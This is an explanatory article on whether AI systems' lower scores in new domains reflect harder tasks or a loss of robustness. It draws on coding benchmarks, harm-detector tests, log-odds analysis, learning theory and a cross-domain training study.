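# Telling a harder task from a loss of robustness when AI systems are tested in new domains

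## What a lower score in a new domain can mean

AI systems often do worse on material unlike their training data. A program that sorts book reviews into favourable and unfavourable may misjudge reviews of airlines. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a sepsis-warning model, used at hundreds of US hospitals, that performed substantially worse there than its vendor had claimed. A system is robust if its ability carries over to new material. A lower score alone does not establish that a system lacks robustness, though that is the usual conclusion. The new material may be harder, and then even a very robust system would score lower on it.

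Take a system that scores 90 out of 100 on test cases from its own domain and 75 on cases from a new one. The numbers come from a thought experiment by Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, a study of language-processing models. The same 15-point drop, they argue, can hide a real but smaller failure or no failure at all, depending on what a system trained in the new domain would have scored there. Without that extra score, at least four explanations are open:

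- The new items are harder, and would be harder for any system, including one that had learned from the new domain.
- The system fails to carry over what it can do. The items look different from its training data, or call for knowledge that the training data lacked, though a system with the right training would find them no harder. The part of a drop that has this cause is the loss of robustness.
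- The 90 was too high. If test items or close copies of them were in the training data, a problem known as contamination, the system could partly recall the answers, and the 75 may be the more accurate figure.
- The new test is defective. Its answer key is wrong, its questions leave out something essential, or its grading rejects correct answers.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and all four have been relevant in testing AI systems that write software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real problem reports in public projects. In September 2025 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI developers, released a successor called SWE-Bench Pro. Most top models solved over 70% of the older tasks, but the best of them solved only about 23% of the new ones. In its announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), Scale AI attributed this fall to the new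 test's greater difficulty and realism. The accompanying paper, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), gives some support for this explanation. It reports that the new tasks' reference solutions average 107.4 lines of code across 4.1 files, whereas 161 of the 500 older tasks needed a change of only one or two lines.

Scores fell again on a subset of tasks from private company code, which Scale AI described as a more realistic measure of generalization. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 22.7% to 17.8%. But private code might also be harder, and the scores alone don't show whether the drop comes from difficulty or weaker generalization. OpenAI also questioned the tests themselves. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported contamination in the older set, and later the same year *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that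 about 30% of the newer tasks were broken.

Test conditions can also change a score. GPT-5 scored about 23% on the public tasks in Scale AI's announcement and 41.8% on the public tasks in the paper by Deng and colleagues, with the same agent software but presumably different settings. Step limits, cost limits and the amount of detail in the prompt can all affect a score, so a comparison between two domains means little unless these match.

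### Domains and shifts

Calderon and colleagues note that "domain" has no agreed definition. Researchers use the word for differences of topic, style, genre and medium. Calderon and colleagues define a domain as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and correct answers Y. That is, a domain is a source of test cases, such as a subject, a language or a hospital, with its own distribution of inputs and correct answers. The source domain is the one in which a system was trained or first tested, and the target domain is the new one.

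The distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) is how often each kind of input appears. P(Y | X) is the probability of each answer given the input. A shift is a change in either factor or both.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons, which look different but have the same correct answers.

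In concept shift, the relation between the input and the expected answer changes. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States. The expected answer for the same picture of a can may be "soda" in one region and "pop" in another.

Concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and answers, limits how robust a system can reasonably be expected to be. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), no system can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind, because nothing in its training data contains the change. The system needs further learning, possibly from new labelled examples. A drop in score caused by concept shift still counts as a loss of robustness, since a system trained in the target domain would not suffer it. But better training on the old data could have prevented the drop only if the input had included something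 that indicated the change, such as the region.

Knowing the type of shift does not tell you whether the target domain is harder. Moving from photographs to cartoons changes the inputs, but cartoons may be as easy as photographs for a program that learned from cartoons. Moving to blurred photographs taken at night also changes the inputs, but those would be hard for any program. An error in the test's answer key can also be mistaken for concept shift, because the recorded answer to a familiar kind of input has changed even though the true answer has not.

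### Three senses of "harder"

Arguments about lower scores often slide between three meanings of "harder", and they need separate evidence.

An item may be hard for people. Researchers measure this by the share of people who get it wrong, by expert ratings, or sometimes by how much human judges disagree about it.

An item may be hard for the best available system, but only at a given time. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models on the same 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models may not explain the whole rise, but by the end of that period most of the tasks were no longer hard for the best system.

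An item may also lack the information needed to answer it reliably. One task in SWE-bench Verified required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so any solution that used a different name failed, however good it was. When GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, the company took this as a sign of contamination. Information can be missing even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a system has to predict from census data whether a person has a job. If two people have identical entries and only one of them works, no system can get both right, so the highest achievable score is lower in a domain with many such pairs.

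A set of Dutch word puzzles shows that a task can be hard in one of these senses but not another. *The Shared Word* (2026) groups 200 puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three were wrong. Those puzzles were therefore hard for people, but mostly answerable from the clues and mostly not hard for a leading system. A manual inspection found no single cause. Human and machine difficulty were still related, since model accuracy generally rose with the number of correct human judgments. A weaker model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 17.8% of the puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong and 46.8% of those on which all three were correct.

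Models can also fail on items that most people find easy. In the letter puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people on average found words such as "data" and "papa", but the models missed these words more than 92% of the time.

*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on a French trivia test, using the topics where the models scored highest and lowest. People's scores declined gradually from beginner questions to expert ones, while the models' scores on unfamiliar topics were close to random guessing at every level. Beginner questions on those topics were easy for people but not for the models, so a tester who judged difficulty by the human scores would attribute the whole drop in the models' scores to a loss of robustness. That may be right, but it assumes that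 a model trained on the topic would do well on the beginner questions, which the human scores do not show.

Human disagreement is an even less direct guide to difficulty. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many results on automatic marking of short answers, found no reliable link between how much human markers disagree on an item and how well language models mark it. Markers disagree when a question is ambiguous or the marking scheme is vague, which makes reliable marking closer to impossible than to hard. Models often fail for other reasons, such as children's spelling.

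Interpreting the drop from 90 to 75 requires comparing this system with a similar one trained on the target domain. Human difficulty can substitute for that comparison only to the extent that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for a system trained on that domain.

### What depends on the answer

If the new items are harder for any system, retraining will help little, and the people in charge can either accept the 75 or keep the system out of uses for which 75 is too low. If the cause is a loss of robustness, retraining on labelled examples from the target domain may recover most of the drop. If contamination inflated the 90, the system performs no worse in the new domain than it did in the old one, and its owners should stop relying on the 90. If the test is defective, it needs repair before anyone draws a conclusion from it.

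Cai and colleagues discuss a model that predicts employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where there is enough labelled data to test the model but too little to train a new one. If Maryland has more of the people whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia, the developers can reweight the old data to resemble Maryland's population. If Maryland has groups that were rare or absent in the old data, they can survey those groups. And if people with the same recorded traits have different chances of having a job in the two states, they need more labelled data from Maryland, or extra inputs that account for the difference. A team that didn't check which of these caused the drop could easily pay for a survey it didn't need.

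Misdiagnosing a safety system's lower score can also leave a hazard in place. Harm detectors, often called guardrails, screen users' requests to a language model and the model's responses. Developers train most of them on general material. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on finance, medicine and law, using 2,275 items labelled by experts in those fields. One example request was "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk, so the request asks for help hiding risk. A detector that hasn't learned this meaning may not block the request.

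WildGuard, a strong general detector, trailed a detector trained on these three fields by up to 8.9% on requests and 15.3% on responses. The other detector did better on the same items, so the shortfall cannot be due entirely to items that are hard for every system. The natural explanation is that WildGuard lacks domain knowledge, which would suggest retraining it, but this is probably only part of the cause. The better detector was trained on data produced by the same procedure as the test, so part of its lead may come from familiarity with the wording that procedure produces. Some labels are also debatable. The dataset labels a question about making a risk-free profit from betting odds as harmful, even though, according to the accompanying explanation, such betting is not always illegal. A detector that doesn't flag this question may be applying a different policy rather than missing a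 danger.

Other tests of harm detectors suggest that the problem is common and has mixed causes. *Poly-Guard* (2025) ran 19 detectors across eight domains and found that different detectors did well in different domains, which would be odd if some domains were just harder for all of them. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) found that models with strong results on public benchmarks did clearly worse on posts from the social network Mastodon. The material was unfamiliar, but the labels were also unreliable, and many posts fitted several categories of harm although the scoring allowed only one.

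A bank that wants to use a general detector should choose its next step based on what caused the lower score. If the misses come from vocabulary, it should retrain the detector on financial material. If they come from disputed labels, it should settle its policy and correct the test. If the text of a request often does not reveal its purpose, more training will not help much, and the bank needs human review or narrower use. If the bank assumes that finance is simply harder when the cause is vocabulary, people who know the jargon could still evade the detector.

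Several kinds of evidence can help distinguish a harder task from a loss of robustness. Training systems on both domains shows how well a comparable system does in the new domain after learning from it. Rebuilt and altered test sets show whether a score drops when the items are new but the intended task is the same. Human performance on both tests measures difficulty independently of any AI system. Statisticians can use many models' answers to estimate each item's difficulty together with each model's ability. Comparing scores across models and benchmarks shows whether one system falls further than others that started from the same score. Reweighting the cases so that both domains have the same proportions of easy and hard ones shows how much of a drop would remain.

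## What scores alone can and cannot show

Suppose a tester has only the scores of many systems in both domains, with no system trained on the target domain and no independent information about how hard its items are. The tester can work out from the scores that one system held up better than another, but not how much robustness all the systems lost in common. Adding more systems or items does not help. The reason is algebraic and is easiest to follow in log-odds.

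The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A system that gets 90% of items right has odds of 9 to 1, and one that gets 75% right has odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is about 2.20 at 90%, 1.10 at 75%, 0 at 50%, and negative below 50%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so one can add and subtract them without predicting a score above 100% or below 0%.

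### Why a shared loss stays hidden

A simple model of a score has three terms:

log-odds of success = ability of the model − difficulty of the domain − that model's own loss in the domain

We measure the target domain's difficulty relative to the source domain, so the source's difficulty is zero. A model's loss of robustness is also zero in the source, by definition. The model's drop in log-odds from source to target is therefore the target's difficulty plus the model's loss of robustness there.

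Take model A, which falls from 90% to 75%, a drop of 1.10 in log-odds. The target may be 1.10 harder, with no loss of robustness. It may be no harder at all, with a loss of 1.10. Or it may be 0.50 harder, with a loss of 0.60. More models don't settle the matter, because one can add any constant c to the domain's difficulty and subtract it from every model's loss:

ability − (difficulty + c) − (loss − c)
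= ability − difficulty − loss

Every prediction stays the same, so no set of scores can favour one value of c over another. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable.

Scores can show how much more robustness one model lost than another, because the target's added difficulty cancels when one drop is subtracted from the other. If model C falls from 90% to 60%, its drop is 1.79 in log-odds. A's drop is 1.10, so C lost 0.69 more than A however hard the target is. The scores don't show the size of each loss, which could be 0 for A and 0.69 for C, or 1.10 for A and 1.79 for C. A tester who assumes that no model ever gains from the move can rule out a target more than 1.10 harder, since A's loss would then be negative. That assumption isn't safe, because Calderon and colleagues describe shifts in which a system trained elsewhere outscores one trained on the target.

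Specialists in educational testing face the same problem with people. When one group scores lower on a test, its members may have less of the ability being tested, or the items may be harder for them than for others of equal ability, which is called differential item functioning (DIF). Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that the two can't be separated without further assumptions. With at least three items and enough test-takers in both groups, the answers determine everything in their model except one constant, which sets how much of the difference is attributed to ability and how much to the items.

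Putting AI models and tests on a common scale requires choosing a zero point. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated the capabilities of 179 models and the difficulties of 38 benchmarks together, and set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. This convention makes the numbers unique but provides no evidence about robustness. The statistical model has no separate term for loss of robustness, so anything that lowers all models' scores on a benchmark counts as that benchmark's difficulty. Differences between models are still visible. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images.

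The choice matters more when researchers interpret a drop that every model shares. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested about 80 language models in English and 13 other languages. On questions that needed no local knowledge, the models' estimated ability was on average 0.79 log-odds lower in the other languages than in English, and no model did better in any of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to weaker proficiency in those languages. They state their assumption that a question is equally hard in every language, but the same scores would have appeared if translation had made the questions 0.79 log-odds harder for any reader. They hired native speakers to check translations of the questions about local culture, but the questions behind the 0.79 figure came from an existing translated collection.

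AceGPT-v2, a model adapted to Arabic, scored 0.23 lower in Arabic than in English, while general models scored 0.75 lower on average. A fault that made the Arabic questions harder for every model by the same amount would not explain the 0.52 difference between those drops.

### Points or log-odds

Even the difference between two models' drops in score depends on how one measures them. For example, model A might fall from 90% to 75% while model B falls from 80% to 57%.

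| Measure of the drop | Model A | Model B | Which looks less robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 15 | 23 | B |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.10 | 1.10 | neither |
| Growth in errors | 2.5 times | 2.15 times | A |

Both models' odds of answering correctly fell to about a third, so their drops in log-odds are nearly equal. But A's error rate rose from 10% to 25%, a factor of 2.5, while B's rose from 20% to 43%, a factor of about 2.2, so A did worse by relative increase in errors.

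Each scale depends on an assumption about how a harder domain affects a perfectly robust model. Comparing drops in points means assuming that extra difficulty takes the same number of points from every such model. That can't be right near the ends of the scale, since a model that scores 10% can't lose 15 points. Comparing log-odds means assuming that extra difficulty divides every such model's odds by the same factor, which seems a more plausible assumption.

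In real data, the choice between percentage points and log-odds can change which model looks more robust. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt CIFAR-10, a standard image classification test, by repeating the original procedure with new images. The best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a much weaker model's fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The weaker model lost more than four times as many percentage points, and Recht and colleagues concluded from the whole set of models that robustness improves with accuracy. In log-odds, however, the best model lost more, about 1.06 compared with about 0.78. The margins of error are wide enough that this reversal could be chance, but the best model no longer has a large advantage on this scale.

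On a third scale, the probit, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, both models fell by about 0.45. Recht and colleagues found that this scale fitted their scores better than plain percentages. They illustrate a possible reason by giving each image a difficulty and each model a skill. If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, every model drops by the same amount on the probit scale. If the new images vary more, stronger models drop further, even though none has lost any robustness. We can therefore conclude that one model lost more robustness than another only if we use a scale on which extra difficulty moves all robust models equally.

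The problem doesn't arise when two models start from the same score. A and C both score 90% in the source, and C scores lower in the target, so C lost more on any scale that preserves the order of scores. Effective robustness builds on this idea by comparing a model's target score with the score one would expect from other models' results. For models that start far apart, it seems best to report both points and log-odds. Points matter to users because they show how many extra mistakes to expect in 100 cases. But if one model looks more robust in points and the other in log-odds, the scores don't support a claim either way.

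### Ceilings, floors and guessing

Log-odds treat 0% and 100% as the limits of a score, but many tests have narrower limits. Ho and colleagues note that random guessing scores about 25% on four-option questions, and that errors in a benchmark can keep even an excellent model below 100%.

Suppose A and B were answering four-option questions and guessed whenever they didn't know the answer. A score of 75% would then mean that the model knew two thirds of the answers and guessed a quarter of the rest correctly. After correcting all four scores for guessing, A's drop is 1.18 in log-odds and B's is 1.31, so they are no longer tied and B looks less robust again.

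A faulty answer key also distorts the comparison, by lowering the highest possible score. If the key is wrong on 5% of the target's questions, and no model happens to match the wrong answers, A got 75 out of a possible 95. A's drop then shrinks from 1.10 to 0.88, and B's to 0.98. The part of each drop that this correction removes was caused by the faulty key and reflects neither difficulty nor robustness.

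Models that score near the floor or ceiling of a test give little information. A model that guesses in both the source and target domains shows no drop, because its score was already at chance. Near 100%, noise from a single question can look like a serious failure. On a test of 100 items, going from 99 correct to 98 is a drop of 0.70 in log-odds, whereas going from 60 to 59 is a drop of 0.04. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for a related reason, which is that few models had yet scored well on them. When nearly every score is close to the floor, the data barely constrain estimates of a test's difficulty.

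### A bound from learning theory

A well-known theorem relates a classifier's errors in two domains without assuming any scale of difficulty. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered classifiers that give one of two answers, such as whether a review is favourable. The developer picks a classifier from a fixed class, for example all those that add up weighted word counts. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, the theorem is:

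target error ≤ source error + divergence + λ

The source error is how often the chosen classifier is wrong in the source domain.

The divergence term measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that classifiers of this class can detect. Any two classifiers in the class disagree with each other on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence term is the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs. Estimating it doesn't require the correct answers. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell source reviews from target reviews. The better this works, the further apart the domains are.

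The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class reaches. The joint best is the classifier that reaches this minimum.

The proof takes three steps. On target inputs, the chosen classifier can be wrong only where the joint best classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on target inputs exceeds their rate on source inputs by at most the divergence. On source inputs, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The chosen classifier's target error is therefore at most its source error plus the divergence plus λ, the sum of the joint best classifier's errors in the two domains.

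A large λ alone doesn't distinguish a hard target from a conflict between the domains over the right answers, because λ includes both, along with errors in the source. A hard target raises λ. If no classifier can get below 5% error in the source or 15% in the target, λ is at least 20%. Conflict raises it too. Suppose, in the soft drinks example, that the right answer for the same pictures is always "soda" in the source region and always "pop" in the target region. Each domain is trivially easy for a classifier trained there, but a classifier that is always right in one region is always wrong in the other, so λ is 100%. A system that moved between these regions would fail completely, and all of its failure would be a loss of robustness, even though the divergence is zero because the pictures haven't changed.

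The theorem also gives only an upper limit. Suppose A's error rises from 10% to 25%, while the divergence is 30 points and λ is 20. The theorem guarantees that A's target error is at most 60%, which doesn't help explain the 15-point rise. The divergence and λ add up to 50 points, and there is no reason to split the 15 between them in the ratio of 30 to 20. The divergence comes from the worst pair of classifiers in the class, and A may behave like neither of them.

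In Ben-David and colleagues' experiments on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target, the estimated distance from books or DVDs was by itself well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. They warn that the values they plot should not be read as numerical estimates of the true error. The distance was still useful for comparing sources, since more distant ones led to higher target error. Estimating λ takes labelled data from the target, and they remark that anyone with enough of that would have no need to adapt a source classifier. For the reviews, they assumed that λ was small and left it out.

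### What breaks the tie

To divide a drop between difficulty and loss, a tester needs information from outside the scores.

One useful reference point is the score of a comparable system trained on the target domain. In the thought experiment by Calderon and colleagues, a system's score falls from 90 to 75 in the new domain. Suppose that a comparable system trained on the new domain scores 80 there. The in-domain difference is then 10 points, and the remaining 5 are the target drop, the part that training on the target would have avoided. If the target-trained system scores only 70, the in-domain difference is 20 and the target drop is −5, so there is no sign of a loss of robustness.

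Finding a fair comparison is difficult. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, calls measuring the resulting drops in performance "a crucial but subtle question", and its developers had to choose the comparison case by case. Sometimes only a little target data is available for training. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes a check in which a model was trained on the original training set plus 1,010 images from a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test. It scored 85.06% and 85.36% on the remaining new images in two runs, against 84.9% without the extra training data. This points to harder images more than unfamiliar ones, but 1,010 images may have been too few for the model to learn much from.

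An outside measure of difficulty can also determine the constant. Suppose people score 95% on the source test and 88% on the target test, a fall of 0.95 in log-odds. Then 0.95 of A's drop of 1.10 is due to difficulty and 0.15 to lost robustness, but only if the target is harder for a robust system by the same amount as it is for people.

The tester may instead have some items that are known to be equally hard in both domains, which statisticians call anchors. A drop on the anchors can't come from difficulty, so it must be a loss of robustness. If that loss is the same on the other items, the rest of their drop comes from difficulty. This method fails if an anchor is not equally hard in both domains. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example with five items and two groups of test-takers. At equal ability, three of the items are equally hard for both groups,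 and the other two are easier for one group by 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. An analyst who uses the item with the 0.8 difference as the anchor will overestimate that group's ability by 0.8 and wrongly conclude that the three sound items are 0.8 harder for that group. This incorrect model fits the answers exactly as well as the correct one, so the analyst can't find the error by checking the fit.

When nobody knows which items are sound, analysts can choose the constant that minimizes the sum of the absolute differences between groups across items. In this example, that sets the median difference to zero and recovers the truth, because three of the five items are unaffected. Chen and colleagues show that the method picks the right constant whenever more than half of the items are unaffected, at least when all items distinguish equally well between stronger and weaker test-takers. It is reasonable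 to expect that most items are unaffected in a school exam that experts have reviewed for fairness. That assumption is much less safe in a new domain, which may make nearly every item harder, and an analyst who used the method there would mistake most of the extra difficulty for lost ability.

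## Training on both domains

One way to find out how hard a new domain is for a system is to train a comparable system there. Calderon and colleagues did this for seven language tasks. For each task, they collected five or six domains, trained models on each domain separately, and tested every model on all of them. Six domains give 36 scores for each type of model, of which six come from testing a model on its training domain and 30 from testing it on a domain it wasn't trained on.

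### Source drop and target drop

Three scores matter for each move. The source in-domain score comes from training and testing on the source, and the target in-domain score from training and testing on the target. The cross-domain score comes from training on the source and testing on the target. Subtracting them in pairs gives three differences:

source drop = source in-domain score − cross-domain score
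target drop = target in-domain score − cross-domain score
in-domain difference = source in-domain score − target in-domain score

If we add the target drop to the in-domain difference, the target in-domain score cancels and the source drop is left:

source drop = target drop + in-domain difference

Most robustness studies report only the source drop, since measuring it doesn't require training data from the target domain. The equation holds for any three numbers, but the in-domain difference reflects difficulty and the target drop reflects a loss of robustness only if the target-trained system is a good reference.

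The system that falls from 90 to 75 is part of a larger hypothetical example, in which systems trained and tested on the same domain score 90 in domain A, 80 in B and 70 in C.

| Move | Cross-domain score | Source drop | In-domain difference | Target drop | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 75 | 15 | 10 | 5 | Classic |
| A to C | 75 | 15 | 20 | −5 | Observed |
| B to C | 65 | 15 | 10 | 5 | Classic |
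| B to A | 95 | −15 | −10 | −5 | No Challenge |
| C to A | 80 | −10 | −20 | 10 | Unobserved |
| C to B | 75 | −5 | −10 | 5 | Unobserved |

The names in the last column are Calderon and colleagues' terms for the four possible combinations of signs. In the Classic scenario both drops are positive. In the Observed scenario only the source drop is positive, so the score falls even though the system does better than one trained on the target. In the Unobserved scenario only the target drop is positive. The system that moves from C to A improves from 70 to 80, which a tester would probably take as a good result, but a system trained on A would have scored 90. In the No Challenge scenario neither drop is positive.

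A system trained on another domain can beat one trained on the target domain. This can happen by chance, but Calderon and colleagues also suggest a systematic cause. A collection of graduate mathematics problems may include some easy warm-up problems. A model trained on elementary mathematics can solve those, but the graduate collection may be so hard that a model trained on it doesn't learn even the elementary concepts.

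The source drop and the target drop both average 2.5 points over all six moves. They are equal because each domain is the source as often as it is the target, so the in-domain differences cancel. But over the three moves to a harder domain, the source drop averages 15 points and the target drop averages 1.7. Researchers who test robustness on deliberately difficult material and report only the source drop are studying moves of this kind. Calderon and colleagues argue that such studies have made language systems look more fragile than they are.

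### What the study found

The full study covers more than 14,000 shifts and 21 models. Within each task, every domain had the same amount of training data. The table gives results for the two large fine-tuned models compared on each task. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task.

| Task | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
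| Aspect-based sentiment | 21.8–23.9 | 35.3–35.5 | 32.4–34.5 |
| Sentiment | 2.1–3.0 | 9.6–13.9 | 10.3–19.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 1.5 | 4.8–5.5 | 2.9–3.1 |
| Writing titles | 1.2–1.3 | 6.6–6.8 | 4.6–5.1 |
| Summarizing | 0.7–1.0 | 4.6–5.0 | 1.9–2.6 |
| Answering questions | 0.3–0.4 | 6.0–6.3 | 2.5–2.7 |
| Writing questions | 0.0–0.1 | 4.3–4.4 | 0.8–1.2 |

The scores for the three writing tasks (titles, summaries and questions) measure similarity to a reference text, so one point on these tasks is not equivalent to one point on the others.

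In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a system has to identify which feature of a product or service a reviewer is discussing and whether the opinion is favourable. The average drop of 22 to 24 points shows that something the models learned did not transfer between domains. Harder targets can't explain the drop, because differences in in-domain scores cancel when averaged over all pairs of domains. Part of it is probably due to vocabulary, since laptop reviews discuss batteries and restaurant reviews discuss waiters. Some may also reflect different labelling conventions, because the domains came from several separately built datasets.

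In question answering, by contrast, the worst source drop was about 6 points, but no target drop exceeded 2.7, so more than half of that source drop was in-domain difference. The domains were subject areas of Wikipedia, such as history and science, and training on one was nearly as good as training on another.

In ordinary sentiment analysis, one model's worst target drop was 19.8 points, while its worst source drop was 13.9. The target domain in the shift with the 19.8-point drop must therefore have been at least 5.9 points easier than the source domain. A tester who looked only at source drops would have underestimated the most serious failure in the task.

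### How much of the drop difficulty explains

Calderon and colleagues also measured how well the in-domain difference predicts each drop, using R², the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relation with another. For fine-tuned models that write questions, the in-domain difference had an R² of 0.96 with the source drop and 0.02 with the target drop. For sentiment analysis, the figures were 0.34 and 0.08. They concluded that a large source drop often results from moving to a harder domain.

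Some of this correlation arises because the source in-domain score is part of both the in-domain difference and the source drop, so when it happens to be high, both rise. If all three scores were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the in-domain difference would still have an R² of 0.25 with the source drop. It would have the same R² with the target drop, because they share the target in-domain score. The R² values of 0.34 for sentiment and 0.27 for aspect-based sentiment are not much above this rough baseline. The 0.96 for question writing is far above what the shared term alone would produce.

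The contrast between 0.96 and 0.02 arises because cross-domain scores in question writing follow the target in-domain score closely, with a rank correlation of 0.95, compared with −0.28 for the source in-domain score. So the scores depended much more on which domain the model was tested on than on which one it was trained on. Calderon and colleagues prove that three patterns are mathematically equivalent if source and target are drawn independently: cross-domain scores covary more with the target in-domain score than with the source one, source drops vary more than target drops, and source drops covary more strongly than target drops with the in-domain difference. These results therefore describe one finding and shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

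A more basic problem is that R² measures variation, not size. If every move to a new domain lowered scores by exactly 20 points more than the in-domain difference, the R² with the source drop would be 1, even though every system had lost 20 points of robustness. Calderon and colleagues point out that a high R² doesn't imply a target drop of zero. For question writing, the better evidence is that the target drops were small, never more than 1.2 points in the two large models. For sentiment, neither the R² nor the target drops support the claim that difficulty explains most of the loss.

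The researchers also measured how much word frequencies differed between domains, without using test scores. In sentiment analysis with fine-tuned models, this difference had a correlation of 0.73 with the target drop and 0.43 with the source drop. This gives some reason to trust the target drop as a measure of robustness, since a drop caused by unfamiliar material should tend to be larger when the domains differ more. In several other tasks, however, both correlations were weak.

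The second result comes from a smaller sentiment model, in which the researchers froze the part that converts words into numbers so that training on one domain couldn't alter it. The average in-domain score stayed at 95.1, but the worst target drop fell from 19.2 points to 13.0. The domains were no easier than before, so at least 6 points of the original drop came from a failure to transfer. On the sentence-comparison task, the same change slightly increased the worst drops.

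### What affects the target-trained score

The target drop depends on how well the target-trained system learned its domain. Suppose B's score of 80 required 10,000 labelled examples, and a tester with only 500 gets 76. The target drop from A to B shrinks from 5 points to 1, and the in-domain difference grows from 10 to 14. The tester will attribute nearly all of the drop to difficulty, even though the system under test and the test are the same as before.

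Calderon and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by giving every domain the same amount of training data, but the result applies only to that amount. When they increased it, the drops in summarizing and title writing grew, even though scores improved.

Labelling errors can distort the comparison in either direction:

- Random errors in the target's test labels lower both the cross-domain score and the target in-domain score. Most of their effect ends up in the in-domain difference, where it looks like difficulty.
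- Errors in the target's training labels harm only the target-trained system, so they make the target drop too small.
- If the target's annotators consistently followed an unusual convention, only the target-trained system can learn it. The target drop then includes a disagreement about labels that has little to do with ability.

The choice of training settings also affects the measured drop. Calderon and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate using held-out data from the training domain, which favours in-domain scores. *WILDS*, the collection of datasets with practical shifts, instead uses settings that worked well on a separate set of unfamiliar domains. According to the paper, this makes its in-domain scores slightly too low and its measured drops slightly too small.

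Individual drops can also be unstable. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, average scores usually settled after a few passes through the training data, but the lowest cross-domain score kept changing substantially. A target drop of two or three points from a single training run is therefore weak evidence, and it is worth repeating the training a few times before interpreting the drop.

The small drops in question answering also depended on the researchers fixing the share of questions with no answer in the accompanying text at 20% in every domain. When they let this share vary between 5% and 40%, one large model's average drop rose only from 0.3 to 0.5 points, but its worst target drop rose from 2.5 to 10.6. In practice the share would rarely be the same in two domains, so the original figures probably understate the drops users would see.

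### When target data is scarce

To isolate the effect of a shift, WILDS recommends comparing two systems on the same target cases. Ideally, one is trained on source examples and the other on an equally large set of target examples. None of the ten datasets in WILDS had enough target data for this, so WILDS often replaces part of the source training set with target examples and tests on the rest of the target examples.

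In one dataset, a system has to locate the heads of grain in photographs of wheat fields. A detector trained on European images scored 77.1% on other European images and 51.2% on images from Australia and North America, a source drop of 25.9 points. The dataset's developers then replaced some of the European training images with half of the target images, keeping the training set the same size. On the other half of the target images, the detector trained on this mixture scored 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the one trained only on European images. With the test images held fixed, the drop was therefore 13.7 points, about half the source drop.

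The rest may be due to difficulty, since wheat grows more densely in some regions and tightly packed heads are harder to tell apart. But only about a quarter of the mixed training images came from the target, and the detector had to learn both kinds of field at once. A detector trained on a large set of target images might have scored above 63.3%, in which case the true target drop would be larger than 13.7.

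The results for individual sites are more informative than the average:

| Site | Trained on Europe only | Trained on the mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 77.1% | 78.3% | 1.2 |
| Manhattan, Kansas (2016) | 53.2% | 73.5% | 20.3 |
| Maricopa, Arizona (2 April 2020) | 17.9% | 48.9% | 31.0 |
| Maricopa, Arizona (20 March 2020) | 16.0% | 34.7% | 18.7 |

In Saskatoon, the European detector was about as good as the mixed-trained one. In Kansas, the mixed-trained detector did nearly as well as the European detector did in Europe, so most of the drop there was a loss of robustness. Arizona showed a large loss of robustness, but its images were also hard for the mixed-trained detector, partly because of strong contrast and heads hidden under leaves. Each figure comes from 50 to 100 test images, so small differences between sites mean little.

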